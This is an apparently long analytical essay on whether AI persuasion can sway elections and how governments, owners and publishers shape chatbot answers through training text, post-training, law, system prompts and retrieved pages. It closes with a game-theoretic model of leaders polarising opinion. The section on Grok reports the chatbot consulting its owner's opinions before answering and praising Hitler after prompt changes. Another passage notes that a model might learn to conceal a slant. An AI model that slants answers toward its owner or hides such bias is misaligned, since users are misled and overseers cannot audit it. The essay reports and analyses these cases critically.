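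The penalty also gives campaigns a reason to hide their use of AI. Chen and colleagues had their chatbot present itself as a human to some people and as an AI to others, and it was equally persuasive either way. A campaign that admits to using AI may therefore be just as persuasive but lose some goodwill, which it could keep by hiding the AI until someone finds out.

### What campaign contact achieves in real elections

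The best evidence on persuasion outside the laboratory predates chatbots. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine of their own. In a typical experiment of this kind, a real campaign contacts randomly chosen voters, and researchers later compare them with similar voters it did not contact. Kalla and Broockman's best estimate was that mail, phone calls and canvassing have zero effect on whom Americans vote for in general elections. Their best guess for television and online advertising was also zero, but based on weaker evidence.

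Kalla and Broockman think that contact from a campaign does almost nothing by that stage, because news coverage has already given voters the information they care to remember and most of them choose by party label. The two parties cancelling each other out would not explain this, because the opposing campaign doesn't know who is in which group and so can't direct its reply at only the people the first campaign contacted.

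In the field experiments, contact many months before an election often changed people's preferences, but the change faded before they voted. The same methods usually had no effect close to election day. In the example, a party could talk to voters in the last week to avoid the fading that leaves only a third of the 0.2% effect, but the field experiments suggest that contact this late may have little effect in the first place.

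Campaign contact did work in primaries and ballot measure campaigns, where voters have no party label to follow. Chatbots likewise had their largest effects on little-discussed questions. A leader with a persuasive AI would therefore probably have more success with an obscure referendum than with a presidential race.

It is uncertain whether the finding of zero effect applies to AI, because no campaigner in those experiments could produce facts as fast as a chatbot. But if AI is only two or three times as persuasive as a canvasser, multiplying the canvasser's zero effect by two or three still gives zero. A field experiment that randomly offered voters an AI conversation during a real campaign, then checked their choices near election day, would be much better evidence than this kind of multiplication.

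One exception in general elections may matter more for AI. The canvassing organisation Working America ran experiments early in the campaign to find out which kinds of voters were persuadable, then concentrated on those voters. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *What Campaigns Need to Know about the Difficulty of Persuading*, report that in one state this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than ordinary targeting did. Such experiments take a lot of money and staff, and they found persuadable groups only in some elections. A chatbot could make them much cheaper. Tailoring AI messages to each person has made them only slightly more persuasive so far, but choosing whom to talk to is a different method and could still help.

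### More propaganda does not mean more readers

Governments and their contractors have used AI mostly to write more, which is easy to measure. The clearest before-and-after case is DCWeekly, a Russian influence operation's website that posed as an American news outlet. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examined 22,889 articles that the site published between April and November 2023. Until 20 September, its operators mostly copied articles from other sites and swapped in their own name. After that, they used an OpenAI language model to rewrite the articles with a political slant. They carelessly published some of the model's notes, including one describing the article as favouring Republicans and Trump.

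Daily output rose to 2.4 times its level in the site's more active months. Wack and colleagues chose those months as the baseline because the site had slowed down just before the switch, and using the slow period would have exaggerated the increase. The articles also covered a wider range of topics. The operators could now add the slant to neutral articles from mainstream outlets, whereas before they had needed sources that were already slanted. Other things may have changed at the site at the same time, so AI may not explain all of these differences.

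To check the articles' quality, the researchers had 880 Americans read articles about the war in Ukraine from before or after the switch. Both sets increased agreement with the articles' main claims by about the same amount, and readers found the site equally credible. So AI let the operators publish much more without making each article less persuasive. But because the researchers gave people the articles to read, the survey can't show how many people read the site on their own, or how many of them changed their minds.

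Wack and colleagues think DCWeekly's constant stream of rewritten news served mainly to make the site look real while it spread a dozen or so carefully invented stories. The most successful claimed that Ukraine's President Zelenskyy had bought luxury yachts. Meduza's *«Шторм-1516» — самое мощное оружие России в войне дезинформации* (2026), a Russian-language summary of a Bloomberg investigation, reports that J.D. Vance, then a senator, repeated the yacht story when explaining why he opposed further aid to Ukraine. The story spread because a prominent person found it useful, and the number of other articles on the site probably had little to do with that.

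Earlier propagandists reached large audiences without AI. At the height of Russia's 2016 campaign, about 400 people produced nearly 1,000 items a week, and the campaign reached an estimated 126 million Facebook users, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. AI would let a much smaller team write as much, but researchers still disagree about what effect the campaign had.

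Cheaper writing allows more organisations to take part. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) quotes an investigator at Alethea, a firm that tracks disinformation, who expects many more companies to offer such services now that AI has lowered the cost of entry. The Chinese company GoLaxy entered this discussion in 2025 because of documents about its work. Such documents can show what a company planned or tried to sell, but they are poor evidence of how many people it persuaded.

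AI can also make it look as if many people share an opinion. The Diplomat's *For Beijing's Foreign Disinformation, the Era of AI-Driven Operations Has Arrived* (2025) describes Chinese operatives who used ChatGPT to write comments attacking a Taiwanese game about defeating the Chinese Communist Party, and then to write an article about the "widespread backlash" against the game. Schroeder and colleagues discussed the prospect of coordinated AI-run accounts in *Science* in 2026, and *Full Spectrum Propaganda Explained*, from Georgetown's McCourt School, raises the possibility of fake personas that respond and adapt to the people they meet. Such accounts might influence people simply by making an opinion look popular, an effect that experiments in which one person talks to one chatbot don't measure.

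Domestic political elites also use generative AI for propaganda. Beacken, Trauthig and Woolley (2026), in *Generative AI, propaganda, and digital authoritarianism*, compared Bolivia, Hungary, India, Nigeria, Tunisia and Turkey, and found that elites increasingly use it this way but that their uses vary considerably between countries. They criticise other researchers for assuming that AI will transform propaganda everywhere, regardless of local politics and media.

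### The American midterms of 2026

The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 were a large but uncontrolled test. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* reports that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, found close to 300 ads made with AI and more than $187 million spent promoting them, up from about $50,000 in 2024. Republicans and their allies sponsored most of the ads. One showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, laughing at cards that read "Celebrate 9/11", and another showed James Talarico, the Democratic candidate in Texas, drawing in a Bible with a crayon.

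AI made these advertisements cheaper to produce. IBTimes UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026) reports one campaign ad maker's estimate that a scene that used to cost $2 million to film now costs $200,000 to generate. Sponsors still had to pay to show the ads to voters, so the $187 million shows how much reach they bought with ordinary advertising budgets.

El-Sayed and Talarico both won, and the Democrats won a landslide that many polls had predicted. Some researchers and strategists thought the scenes were too absurd to believe and may have made the sponsors look manipulative. Talarico ended his own advertisements with the line "Made by humans, not A.I." His victory doesn't show that the advertisements against him had no effect, since he might have won by more without them. The effects in the example, even the everyday assistants' 1.3 points, would also be too small to detect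 in a landslide.

The foreign operations show more clearly how false stories reach large audiences. On 20 October, a new X account with few followers posted two fake videos accusing Talarico of sexual misconduct. Researchers attributed them to Storm-1516, the Russian group that Meduza links to the yacht story and more than 190 others. According to KPBS's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026), fifteen bot accounts shared the post immediately, but the larger push came about 12 hours later, when three accounts with large followings posted one of the videos. That video had about 857,000 views within a day of its release.

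AI probably helped to make the videos, but people with established audiences did much of the distribution. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot were also repeating the claim the morning after the video appeared, when they had little reliable reporting to draw on. It isn't clear that the Russians intended this. A view is also a weak measure of influence, because it may last a few seconds, and the viewer may live outside Texas or have already decided.

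Ordinary fake accounts showed the widest gap between how much they posted and how many people saw it. UA.News' *Fake bots targeted candidates in five U.S. states* (2026) reports that the monitoring company Cyabra studied six races on four platforms and judged that roughly one post in nine came from fake or secretly coordinated accounts. One account in Kansas had published nearly 11,000 posts since April. Yet real users received 99.8% of the views on X. The post and view figures don't cover exactly the same material, and Cyabra's methods for spotting fakes surely make errors, but the difference is very large. Cyabra also found that real people ran some of the fake accounts, so AI did not produce all the posts Cyabra counted. It found no evidence that these accounts changed votes.

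CNA reports a similar result for three China-linked groups of accounts, which drew attention mostly from within their own circles. Experts told CNA that some operations may not have been discovered yet. Investigators are more likely to notice a clumsy operation than a good one, so foreign influence may be more competent than it looks from the known cases.

### Whether AI will decide elections

In *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, Felix Simon, who studies AI and news at Oxford, argues that AI is unlikely to have much influence on election results in the near future. He accepts that chatbots can change minds in experiments, but argues that political views are hard to move, people distrust political messages, and every message competes with too many others. He compares the current alarm about AI to the alarm over Cambridge Analytica, the company that supposedly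 used psychological targeting to swing the American election and the Brexit referendum in 2016. Later research largely debunked its claimed powers.

Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, takes the opposite view in *Weaponising AI* (2026) and expects AI to decide some close contests. His argument requires only a machine that produces large volumes of plausible claims around the clock and in any language, not one that understands each voter's psychology. He imagines a local candidate running a system from a single laptop that engages voters on social media, learns what they care about and adjusts its arguments. The same personas could stay active across platforms and from one election to the next.

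The left-hand column of the example supports Simon's view. If a campaign has to recruit people for each conversation, 5% is already optimistic, and even that leaves only 0.07% of votes. Olejnik's laptop can write a million replies, but campaigns are mostly not limited by how much they can write. The fake accounts of 2026 published a large share of the posts but got almost none of the views.

The right-hand column supports Olejnik, at least for close contests. Simon's point about scarce attention is much weaker when voters open the assistant themselves. It is plausible but untested that persistent personas also weaken the assumption that only a third of the effect lasts, since an account that talks to the same people every week can renew an effect as it fades.

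However, Olejnik himself expects everyone involved in elections to use these tools soon. Access would then be roughly equal, which is a problem for his argument. Suppose AI assistants reach half of all voters, with three-fifths of the conversations favouring one party and two-fifths the other. If both sides are equally persuasive, the lasting net switch falls from about 0.7% to 0.13%. He replies that the outcome would then depend on who uses AI better. That may be true, but campaigns already compete on skill, and a small advantage in skill is very different from control over public opinion. A much larger effect would require one side to have most of the reach, as it might if a few assistants dominated the market and all leaned the same way.

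Simon's claim about elections is better supported than his other claim, that the greater danger is lost trust. He worries that if governments, parties and the media use AI carelessly, people will come to believe that institutions have got worse or that elections are no longer fair, even if AI has barely affected them. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found that merely reading about a campaign's chatbot lowered people's opinion of the organisation behind it, which supports part of this. People who would never talk to a political chatbot can still hear that the other party uses one, so lost trust could spread far beyond the 5% in the example.

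Fakes can also do damage by giving people an excuse to dismiss real evidence, as Saifuddin Ahmed, a communication researcher in Singapore, told CNA. But a lower rating right after reading a description doesn't show a lasting loss of faith in elections, and some distrust is useful if it makes people harder to manipulate. Measuring the harm would take surveys over many years. Even a clear decline in trust would be hard to blame on AI, because trust in many of these institutions was already low or falling, as Simon notes.

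## How governments and owners can shape chatbot answers

If a few popular AI assistants all favored the same side, they could move far more voters than any campaign's chatbot. Leaders would first have to control what the assistants say, which is the third link in the chain. A chatbot's answer depends on the text its model learned from, post-training, what the law lets the company offer, the system prompt, and any web pages it looks up before answering. Anyone with a website can affect some of these, but only a few engineers can change others.

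### The text a model learns from

Anyone who publishes a lot of free text can influence a model slightly, because developers collect more training text from the web than anyone could read. Governments that control their media have an advantage because they publish large amounts of free text and can delete opposing views. Outsiders can hardly see the effect, since the companies behind the popular chatbots don't disclose their training data.

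The best evidence comes from *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a *Nature* paper that reports six linked studies. The researchers started with 530,694 Chinese newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They then searched CulturaX, a public training dataset with about 189 million Chinese documents, for long passages that matched these articles.

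About 3.1 million documents (1.64%) matched, which is 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned a given political leader or institution, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked those sites would still take in most of the matching documents.

The researchers tested whether commercial models had learned from such text by giving them the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for ordinary phrases from the Chinese web, so the originals were probably in their training data.

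The next experiment tested whether training on state media changes a model's answers. The researchers took Llama 2, an open model trained on little Chinese text, and further trained copies of it on scripted news, other state-controlled news about the same topics, or random Chinese web text. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's in almost 80% of comparisons. All three kinds of text made the answers more favourable, but scripted news had the largest effect. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country.

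Nobody outside the companies knows how closely this resembles the training of a commercial model, so the researchers also put the same questions to commercial models in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers, which were unlabelled and translated into one language. They picked the answer originally given in Chinese as more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. For questions unrelated to China, they picked it about half the time, as expected by chance. Questions from real users gave a similar pattern. The researchers also found a similar pattern across 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of their language. The less press freedom a country had, the more asking in its language shifted answers in its government's favour.

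The original audits used models from 2023 and 2024. Messing, a co-author, repeated the main audits on current models and found the same pattern, with a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and pro-government answers. The newer models also completed far more of the state-media phrases. Governments may shape answers by censoring text as well as by adding it. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* reports signs of censorship bias in every model tested.

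The 75% figure measures how often the Chinese answer was more favourable than the English one, but not by how much. A more favourable answer can still criticise the government. *Ο κρυφός τρόπος με τον οποίο οι δικτατορίες διαμορφώνουν όσα σου λέει*, an article on the Greek news site in.gr, points out that the study doesn't show anyone becoming more loyal to a regime. It also mentions a test by the journalist Kelsey Piper, in which ChatGPT often took anti-authoritarian positions in Chinese and gave information about protests.

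The evidence also doesn't show that Beijing deliberately manipulated American models (Fortune, 2026), and Waight and colleagues think the influence so far has been unintentional. Influencing chatbots through their training text is slow and uncertain, because a leader must publish for years, wait for the next model and hope that the developer doesn't filter the text out. But a government that already runs a large propaganda system can try it at almost no extra cost.

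### Post-training

Post-training gives much more direct control, but to far fewer people. For a closed model, only the developer's engineers and those who can give them orders have access. Post-training changes billions of numbers that nobody can read like a set of instructions, so outsiders have to infer what changed from the model's answers.

In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating pictures of people after users shared historically absurd ones, including racially diverse soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms. Google explained that it had tuned the system to show a range of people but had failed to allow for requests where a range made no sense. Users caught this quickly because the pictures were obviously wrong. A slight bias in how a chatbot explains tax policy would be harder to spot and share.

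Post-training can also remove someone else's slant. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released an altered version of R1, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Perplexity had retrained it on questions about roughly 300 topics that China censors and reported, based largely on its own testing, that the model now answered them. Anyone with a copy of an open model and some computing power can use the same method, but users of a closed model cannot. A government can therefore shape an open model at home and still lose control of the copies abroad.

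### What Chinese law requires

A government that can't retrain a model itself can pass a law requiring the company to do it. The law is usually public, but the list of forbidden words and the questions inspectors ask may not be.

China's rules are the most developed. The central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require services offered to the public to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, undermines national unity or harms the nation's image. A company whose service could sway public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithms. If the company finds illegal output, it must stop the output, retrain the model and tell the authorities. The state can also have foreign services blocked if they don't comply.

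A national standard that took effect in November 2025, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), turns these duties into numbers:

- Developers must reject any source of training text in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy".
- At least 90% of sampled answers must be free of 31 listed risks, which include subversion and separatism as well as discrimination and copyright infringement.
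- Assessors should have a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly.
- They should also have at least 500 questions that the model must refuse and at least 500 that it must not refuse.

Under the last requirement, a model must not refuse certain questions, including ones about China's political system, beliefs, history and heroic martyrs. A chatbot that avoids politics altogether would therefore fail, because it has to discuss China's political system and do so acceptably.

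DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei helped to draft the standard. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated it, doubts that the government can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies are racing to release models. But registration is widespread, and CEIAS, a think tank that studies Asia, counts 611 services registered by November 2025.

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked models from China and elsewhere 145 political questions. According to CEIAS, the Chinese models refused to answer between 30% and 60% of the time, and the Western ones 3% or less. The Chinese models' answers were also shorter and more often inaccurate. The gap shrank on less sensitive questions, which points to censorship rather than to the Chinese models simply being worse.

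Chinese chatbots also give confident false answers, which, unlike refusals, don't let users see that something is missing. In 2026, NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, tested seven of these chatbots on ten claims spread by Chinese state media or pro-China accounts. The chatbots failed to debunk the claims 53% of the time, according to Mediaweek's *Study* (2026).

### The American order on neutral AI

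Democratic governments can also set terms for chatbots, and the United States has done so through its purchasing rules. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires federal agencies to buy only LLMs that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Vendors can show compliance by disclosing things such as the model's system prompt, specifications or test results. A vendor that loses a contract for breaking these terms may have to pay for the model's removal.

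Supporters can make a fairly good case for the order. Any buyer may specify what it wants, and the order doesn't restrict private sales. It cites the Gemini episode, in which a developer's social preferences distorted historical facts. It also makes an exception for judgments that users can see, which is sensible because a slant does the most damage when nobody knows about it.

The main objection is that the order isn't neutral. It names diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of ideological dogma and gives no example from the right. It also has no agreed test for neutrality, so officials who serve the president would decide which answers are biased. A company that wants federal contracts might then avoid answers that annoy the administration. Most developers sell versions of the same few models to everyone, so caution meant for the government could also affect the answers the public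 gets. There is no good measurement of whether this has happened.

Companies' own tests don't settle what counts as neutral. Fortune reports that Anthropic gave its Claude model 94% for political even-handedness. Anthropic made the same request from opposing political sides and compared the answers, concentrating on American politics. A model could score very well on this test and still praise a foreign government in that government's language.

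In a milder approach, Estonia's government-sponsored language institute ranks dozens of models on whether they take positions on topics used in Russian propaganda, according to Ars Technica's *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026). Estonia is too small to order American companies to retrain their models, but it can embarrass them with a low score. Here too, a government-backed body decides which positions count as propaganda.

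### Grok's instructions

The quickest way to change what a chatbot says is to edit its system prompt. The developer or a business that builds a product on the model can do this. Users normally can't see the prompt, but they can sometimes get the chatbot to reveal it. Most of what outsiders know about political changes to system prompts comes from Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X.

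In February 2025, users found an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that said Musk or Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, blamed an employee who had recently joined from OpenAI and made the change without asking. The company reversed the change.

On 14 May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt at about 3:15 that morning, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts, require a review before any employee could change them, and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

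In July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". This time xAI blamed an update to the software around the model. The update, which was live for about 16 hours, added instructions to be blunt, not to worry about offending the politically correct, and to match the tone of the post Grok was answering. According to xAI, the last instruction led Grok to copy extremists.

Later that month, users noticed that the newest version of Grok sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering a controversial question. xAI said the model had reasoned that it had no opinions, so it searched for what the company or Musk might have said. If that explanation is right, Grok could follow its owner's politics without anyone ordering it to. xAI then changed the model's instructions.

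All of these explanations come from xAI, and nobody outside the company has confirmed them. Even if they are true, one employee was able to change what a chatbot told a very large audience, and the company's controls didn't prevent this in February or May. The Grok cases also suggest that it is easy to slant a chatbot's answers but hard to do so precisely. After the May change, Grok brought up South Africa in conversations about baseball, which was presumably unintended. But clumsy changes are much more likely to be noticed, so these cases provide little evidence about how often careful ones succeed.

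### The web pages a chatbot retrieves

Many chatbots now search the web before they answer, so every publisher has a chance to influence the answers. The developer decides which search engine to use and which sites to exclude. News organisations also affect the answers when they block chatbots from their sites. This influence is the easiest for users to see because the chatbot usually links to its sources, but users have to open the links.

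Two tests of the sources chatbots retrieve seem to contradict each other. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, found state-aligned propaganda in 57% of answers. The American public broadcaster NPR reported in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) that chatbots rejected foreign governments' false stories about three-quarters of the time.

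| | FDD | NPR, with NewsGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Date | October and November 2025 | July 2026 |
| Chatbots | ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini | Those three, Copilot, Grok, Meta AI |
| Questions | About 180 on Gaza, Ukraine and Taiwan | 30 on 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran |
| What they counted | Answers that cited a state-aligned source | Answers that rejected the false story |
| Result | 57% | About 75% |

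Both results can be true because FDD counted links and NPR judged answers. An answer that linked to Chinese state media as the origin of a false story but rejected the story would count against the chatbot in FDD's test and in its favor in NPR's. FDD also found that the answers were often more balanced than the sources they cited.

FDD's figure also depends on how many sources each answer cites, because an answer with more links is more likely to include at least one to a state-aligned outlet. In a hypothetical case where one link in ten leads to such an outlet and each answer has eight independent links, 57% of answers would contain at least one. FDD ended every question with an instruction to cite sources, which probably increased the number of links.

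The total depends even more on how "state-aligned" is defined. FDD's staff classified each outlet by hand and counted Al Jazeera, which appeared about 52% of the time, as state-aligned because Qatar funds it and members of the ruling family run it. Treating Al Jazeera as a normal news organisation with a blind spot about Qatar would probably give a much lower total. FDD's finding on Russia is stronger. The Kremlin-aligned outlets Pravda and TASS appeared in answers to 20% of neutral questions about the war in Ukraine.

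ChatGPT wrote that Israel controlled more than 50% of Gaza and cited pages that gave 70% and 81%. Both figures are more than 50%, and the 81% figure includes areas under displacement orders, so this example is weak support for FDD's claim of a serious factual divergence. FDD's explanation for the links to state media is more convincing. State media are free to read, while many Western newspapers charge readers or block AI systems. FDD cites a study in which 71% of major news sites stopped AI systems from retrieving their articles.

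NPR's test was limited to stories that NewsGuard had already investigated, so reliable information was often available. New rumours are harder for chatbots, as when they repeated the false claim about James Talarico on the morning after the video appeared. The test was also fairly strict, since an answer failed if it accepted a false story at first and raised doubts later. Google objected that such answers could still contain useful links, and that the questions were unlike those people normally ask.

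NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search engines, which people often use instead. Chatbots challenged false stories more often than the first page of search results did, and cited state media about as often. The AI summaries above search results challenged false stories less often than the links below them. Propaganda on the web is a problem for search too, and switching to a chatbot may even help.

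NPR asked all its questions in English. In *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, Lin and Blachez (2026) tested 11 chatbots for NewsGuard on ten pro-China claims in English and Mandarin. The chatbots repeated the claims in 24% of their English answers and 33% of their Mandarin answers. When asked in English whether millions of Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president, Mistral's chatbot found no credible evidence, but when asked in Mandarin, it said yes and cited Chinese state media.

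The rankings of individual chatbots in that test deserve little weight, because each gave only 20 answers per language to ordinary questions. Meta AI's rise from 10% to 25%, for example, amounts to three more wrong answers. Three of the 11 chatbots did worse in English. Still, the overall difference fits with the results of Waight and colleagues, although they measured how favourable the answers were rather than whether they were false.

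A foreign government can therefore get chatbots to cite its outlets quite easily, but it has much more trouble getting them to repeat a false story when good reporting exists in the same language. It has a better chance when no one else has covered the story or when it dominates the press in that language.

### Whether a slanted assistant changes its users' views

In most persuasion experiments, researchers tell a chatbot to argue for one side. A slanted assistant is a little different, because people come to it for help and may not expect an argument. Jillian Fisher and colleagues tested slanted assistants in *Biased LLMs Can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025). About 300 American Democrats and Republicans used a chatbot whose instructions made it liberal, conservative or neutral. They gave opinions on little-known political topics in one task, and in another they played a mayor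 dividing money between education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans.

People who used a slanted chatbot moved towards its side in both tasks, including people from the opposite party. Those who knew more about AI moved somewhat less. The sample was small, the slant was strong, and the researchers measured opinions straight after the conversation. The opinion task used obscure topics, where chatbots tend to have their largest effects. The study shows that an assistant can influence people while helping them with a task, but it doesn't show that a few points of slant in ChatGPT would change how a country votes.

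Slanted AI can also change people's views without a conversation. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues had people write about social issues with a tool that suggested how to finish their sentences. Across two experiments with 2,582 people, users' attitudes moved towards the view in the suggestions. Most users didn't notice the bias, and warning them about it made no difference, so labelling biased tools may not solve the problem.

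### Limits on political manipulation

The closest thing to a legal ban is Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025. It forbids AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the techniques seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. The techniques must also cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to. The developer doesn't have to intend any of this. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

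A regulator might argue that the chatbot in the earlier example, which gives users only accurate facts in favour of a tax proposal, is deceptive because users can't see the selection. The regulator would then have to prove that the selection seriously impaired users' judgment and changed their decisions, and that a few points of extra support for the proposal amount to significant harm. Each of these is hard to prove when the system gives every user a different answer, and the last may be impossible. The Act also exempts systems that governments use exclusively for national security. It classes systems meant to influence elections as "high-risk", which doesn't ban them but imposes duties such as documentation and human oversight.

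AI companies' own policies go further in some ways. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies forbid customers from using its services for political campaigning, lobbying or election interference. Anthropic had a similarly broad ban, but in September 2025 narrowed it to uses that deceive people, disrupt democratic processes or target voters. A broad ban is easier to apply, but it also stops a volunteer from getting help with an honest campaign leaflet.

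These policies are terms of use, which the models don't necessarily enforce. In the British experiments, GPT-4o argued for political positions whenever the researchers told it to. A company can also act only after it notices a violation, and it has no practical way to stop people who run an open model on their own computers.

The largest gap is that usage policies bind customers but not the owner, who can change the policy, the prompt and the model. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec describing how it wants its models to behave, and NPR quotes its commitment to evidence-based information from reliable sources. Outsiders can compare ChatGPT's answers with that commitment, and they can read the prompts xAI publishes. Neither the Model Spec nor the prompts would reveal a slant that the company had added in post-training, and the slant would be even harder to find if the model had learned to conceal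 it.

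## What leaders would do with cheaper persuasion

A leader who can slant a popular assistant still needs a reason to do it. He already has ways to stay in power, such as patronage, public spending, censorship and the police. The fourth link in the chain holds only if AI persuasion gives him something that these don't. What he gains depends on what he wants public opinion to look like, and he may not want everyone to agree with him.

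Kunievsky (2025), in *Polarization by Design*, argues that a leader who can persuade people cheaply may prefer an evenly divided public. The paper presents a mathematical model of what a leader would do under certain assumptions, and contains no data on what any leader has done.

### A leader who may change his mind

Imagine a country choosing between two policies, 0 and 1, which could be low and high tariffs. In each period the leader wants one of them, and he can enact it only with majority support. He may want the other one later, because of a war, a recession or a new coalition partner. It makes no difference to the model whether he is serving the public or himself. Kunievsky uses six symbols:

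- *p* is the share of the public that supports policy 1. Everyone else supports policy 0.
- *s* is the policy the leader wants in the current period, either 0 or 1.
- π is the probability that he will want policy 1 in any given period, whatever he wanted before.
- *H* is his benefit from enacting the policy he wants. If the other policy passes, he gets nothing.
- *c*(*x*) is the cost of moving a share *x* of the public from one side to the other. It rises faster than *x*, so moving 10% of people costs more than twice as much as moving 5%.
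- β, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight he gives to the next period. If β is 0.9, a benefit next period is worth 90% of the same benefit now.

The leader learns which policy he wants, decides how far to shift opinion, and then enacts whichever policy the majority supports. If opinion is split exactly in half, he can enact either one, since he would need to sway only a few people. Opinion then stays where he left it until the next period.

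Suppose there are only two periods, so in the second the leader has no future to prepare for. If the majority already supports the policy he wants, he does nothing. If it doesn't, his cheapest way to get a majority is to shift opinion to exactly ½, since converting more people costs more and gains him nothing. This costs *c*(|½ − *p*|) and earns him *H*. Let Δ be the distance at which cost equals benefit, so *c*(Δ) = *H*. A leader who wants policy 1 but lacks a majority will shift opinion to ½ if *p* is above ½ − Δ, and one who wants policy 0 but lacks a majority will do so if *p* is below ½ + Δ. Beyond these cutoffs, he doesn't try to change opinion.

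The leader knows all this in the first period and can prepare for it. In this example, *c*(*x*) = *kx*², where *k* measures how expensive persuasion is, with *H* = 1, π = 0.5 and β = 0.9. Policy 1 has 70% support, and the leader wants it this period. He gets it under every choice considered here, so the figures below omit this period's *H*.

If persuasion is expensive, with *k* = 64, then 64Δ² = 1 and Δ is 0.125. The upper cutoff is 62.5%, so with support at 70%, reversing the majority later would cost the leader more than he would gain. If he leaves opinion alone, he benefits next period only if he still wants policy 1, so his expected benefit is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. He could lower support to 62.5% now for 64 × 0.075² = 0.36, but a reversal from there would cost as much as it gained him. That would leave him with 0.45 − 0.36 = 0.09, less than the 0.45 he expects if he does nothing, so he does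 nothing.

If persuasion is cheaper, with *k* = 16, Δ is 0.25 and the upper cutoff rises to 75%. The leader can now afford to reverse a 70% majority, at a cost of 16 × 0.2² = 0.64. He has an even chance of wanting to, so leaving opinion alone is worth 0.9 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.64), or about 0.61. He does better by lowering support to about 64% straight away. This costs him 0.06 but cuts the cost of a later reversal from 0.64 to about 0.30, which raises his expected payoff to 0.70. He therefore pays to make his own policy less popular because he may later want to reverse it.

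Most of the leader's gain from cheaper persuasion doesn't come from dividing the public. When *k* falls from 64 to 16, his position improves from 0.45 to 0.61 even if he leaves opinion as it is, because he can afford to persuade a majority later. Dividing the public adds another 0.09.

The leader also doesn't divide people further as persuasion gets cheaper still. In this example, his target is 64% at every *k* below about 36. A lower *k* makes it cheaper to shift opinion now, but it also makes a later reversal cheaper, so he needs less insurance. With this cost formula, the two effects cancel. Kunievsky's proof that cheaper persuasion leads to larger steps leaves out the second effect because it holds the value of the future fixed. Kunievsky's numerical solutions are better support. In them, leaders with cheap persuasion intervene from a much wider range of starting points.

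### The long run

With no final period, the same leader never moves opinion further from 50%, and he leaves it at 50% once it gets there, often in a single step. If the leader in the example lowers support to 64% and then wants policy 0, he will persuade just enough people to bring support down to 50%. He can then enact whatever he likes without further persuasion, as long as opinion stays there.

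A leader has more reason to move support towards 50% when he is patient or the stakes are high. If persuasion is expensive and nearly everyone agrees at the start, he may never intervene. He also has less reason to move support towards 50% if he is fairly sure what he will want later. With *k* = 16 and a 90% chance of wanting policy 1 again, he would lower support only to about 68%. This matters because many leaders want much the same things for decades.

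### Two leaders who take turns

Kunievsky then adds a rival who takes power in the next period, can shift opinion at the same cost, and always wants the opposite policy. The rival can easily win over a public close to 50%, so the leader may prefer a majority large enough that reversing it would cost the rival more than *H*. Kunievsky calls such a position a "semi-lock". The lock is only partial because the leader himself may want the other policy by then.

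The table applies his two-period formulas to the same example. Each cell shows support for policy 1 after the leader has acted, with the value to the leader in brackets.

| Cost of persuasion (*k*) | No rival | With a rival |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 70%, unchanged (0.45) | 70%, unchanged (0.45) |
| 16 | 64% (0.70) | 75% (0.41) |
| 6 | 64% (0.83) | 91% (0.19) |
| 3 | 64% (0.86) | 70%, unchanged (0) |

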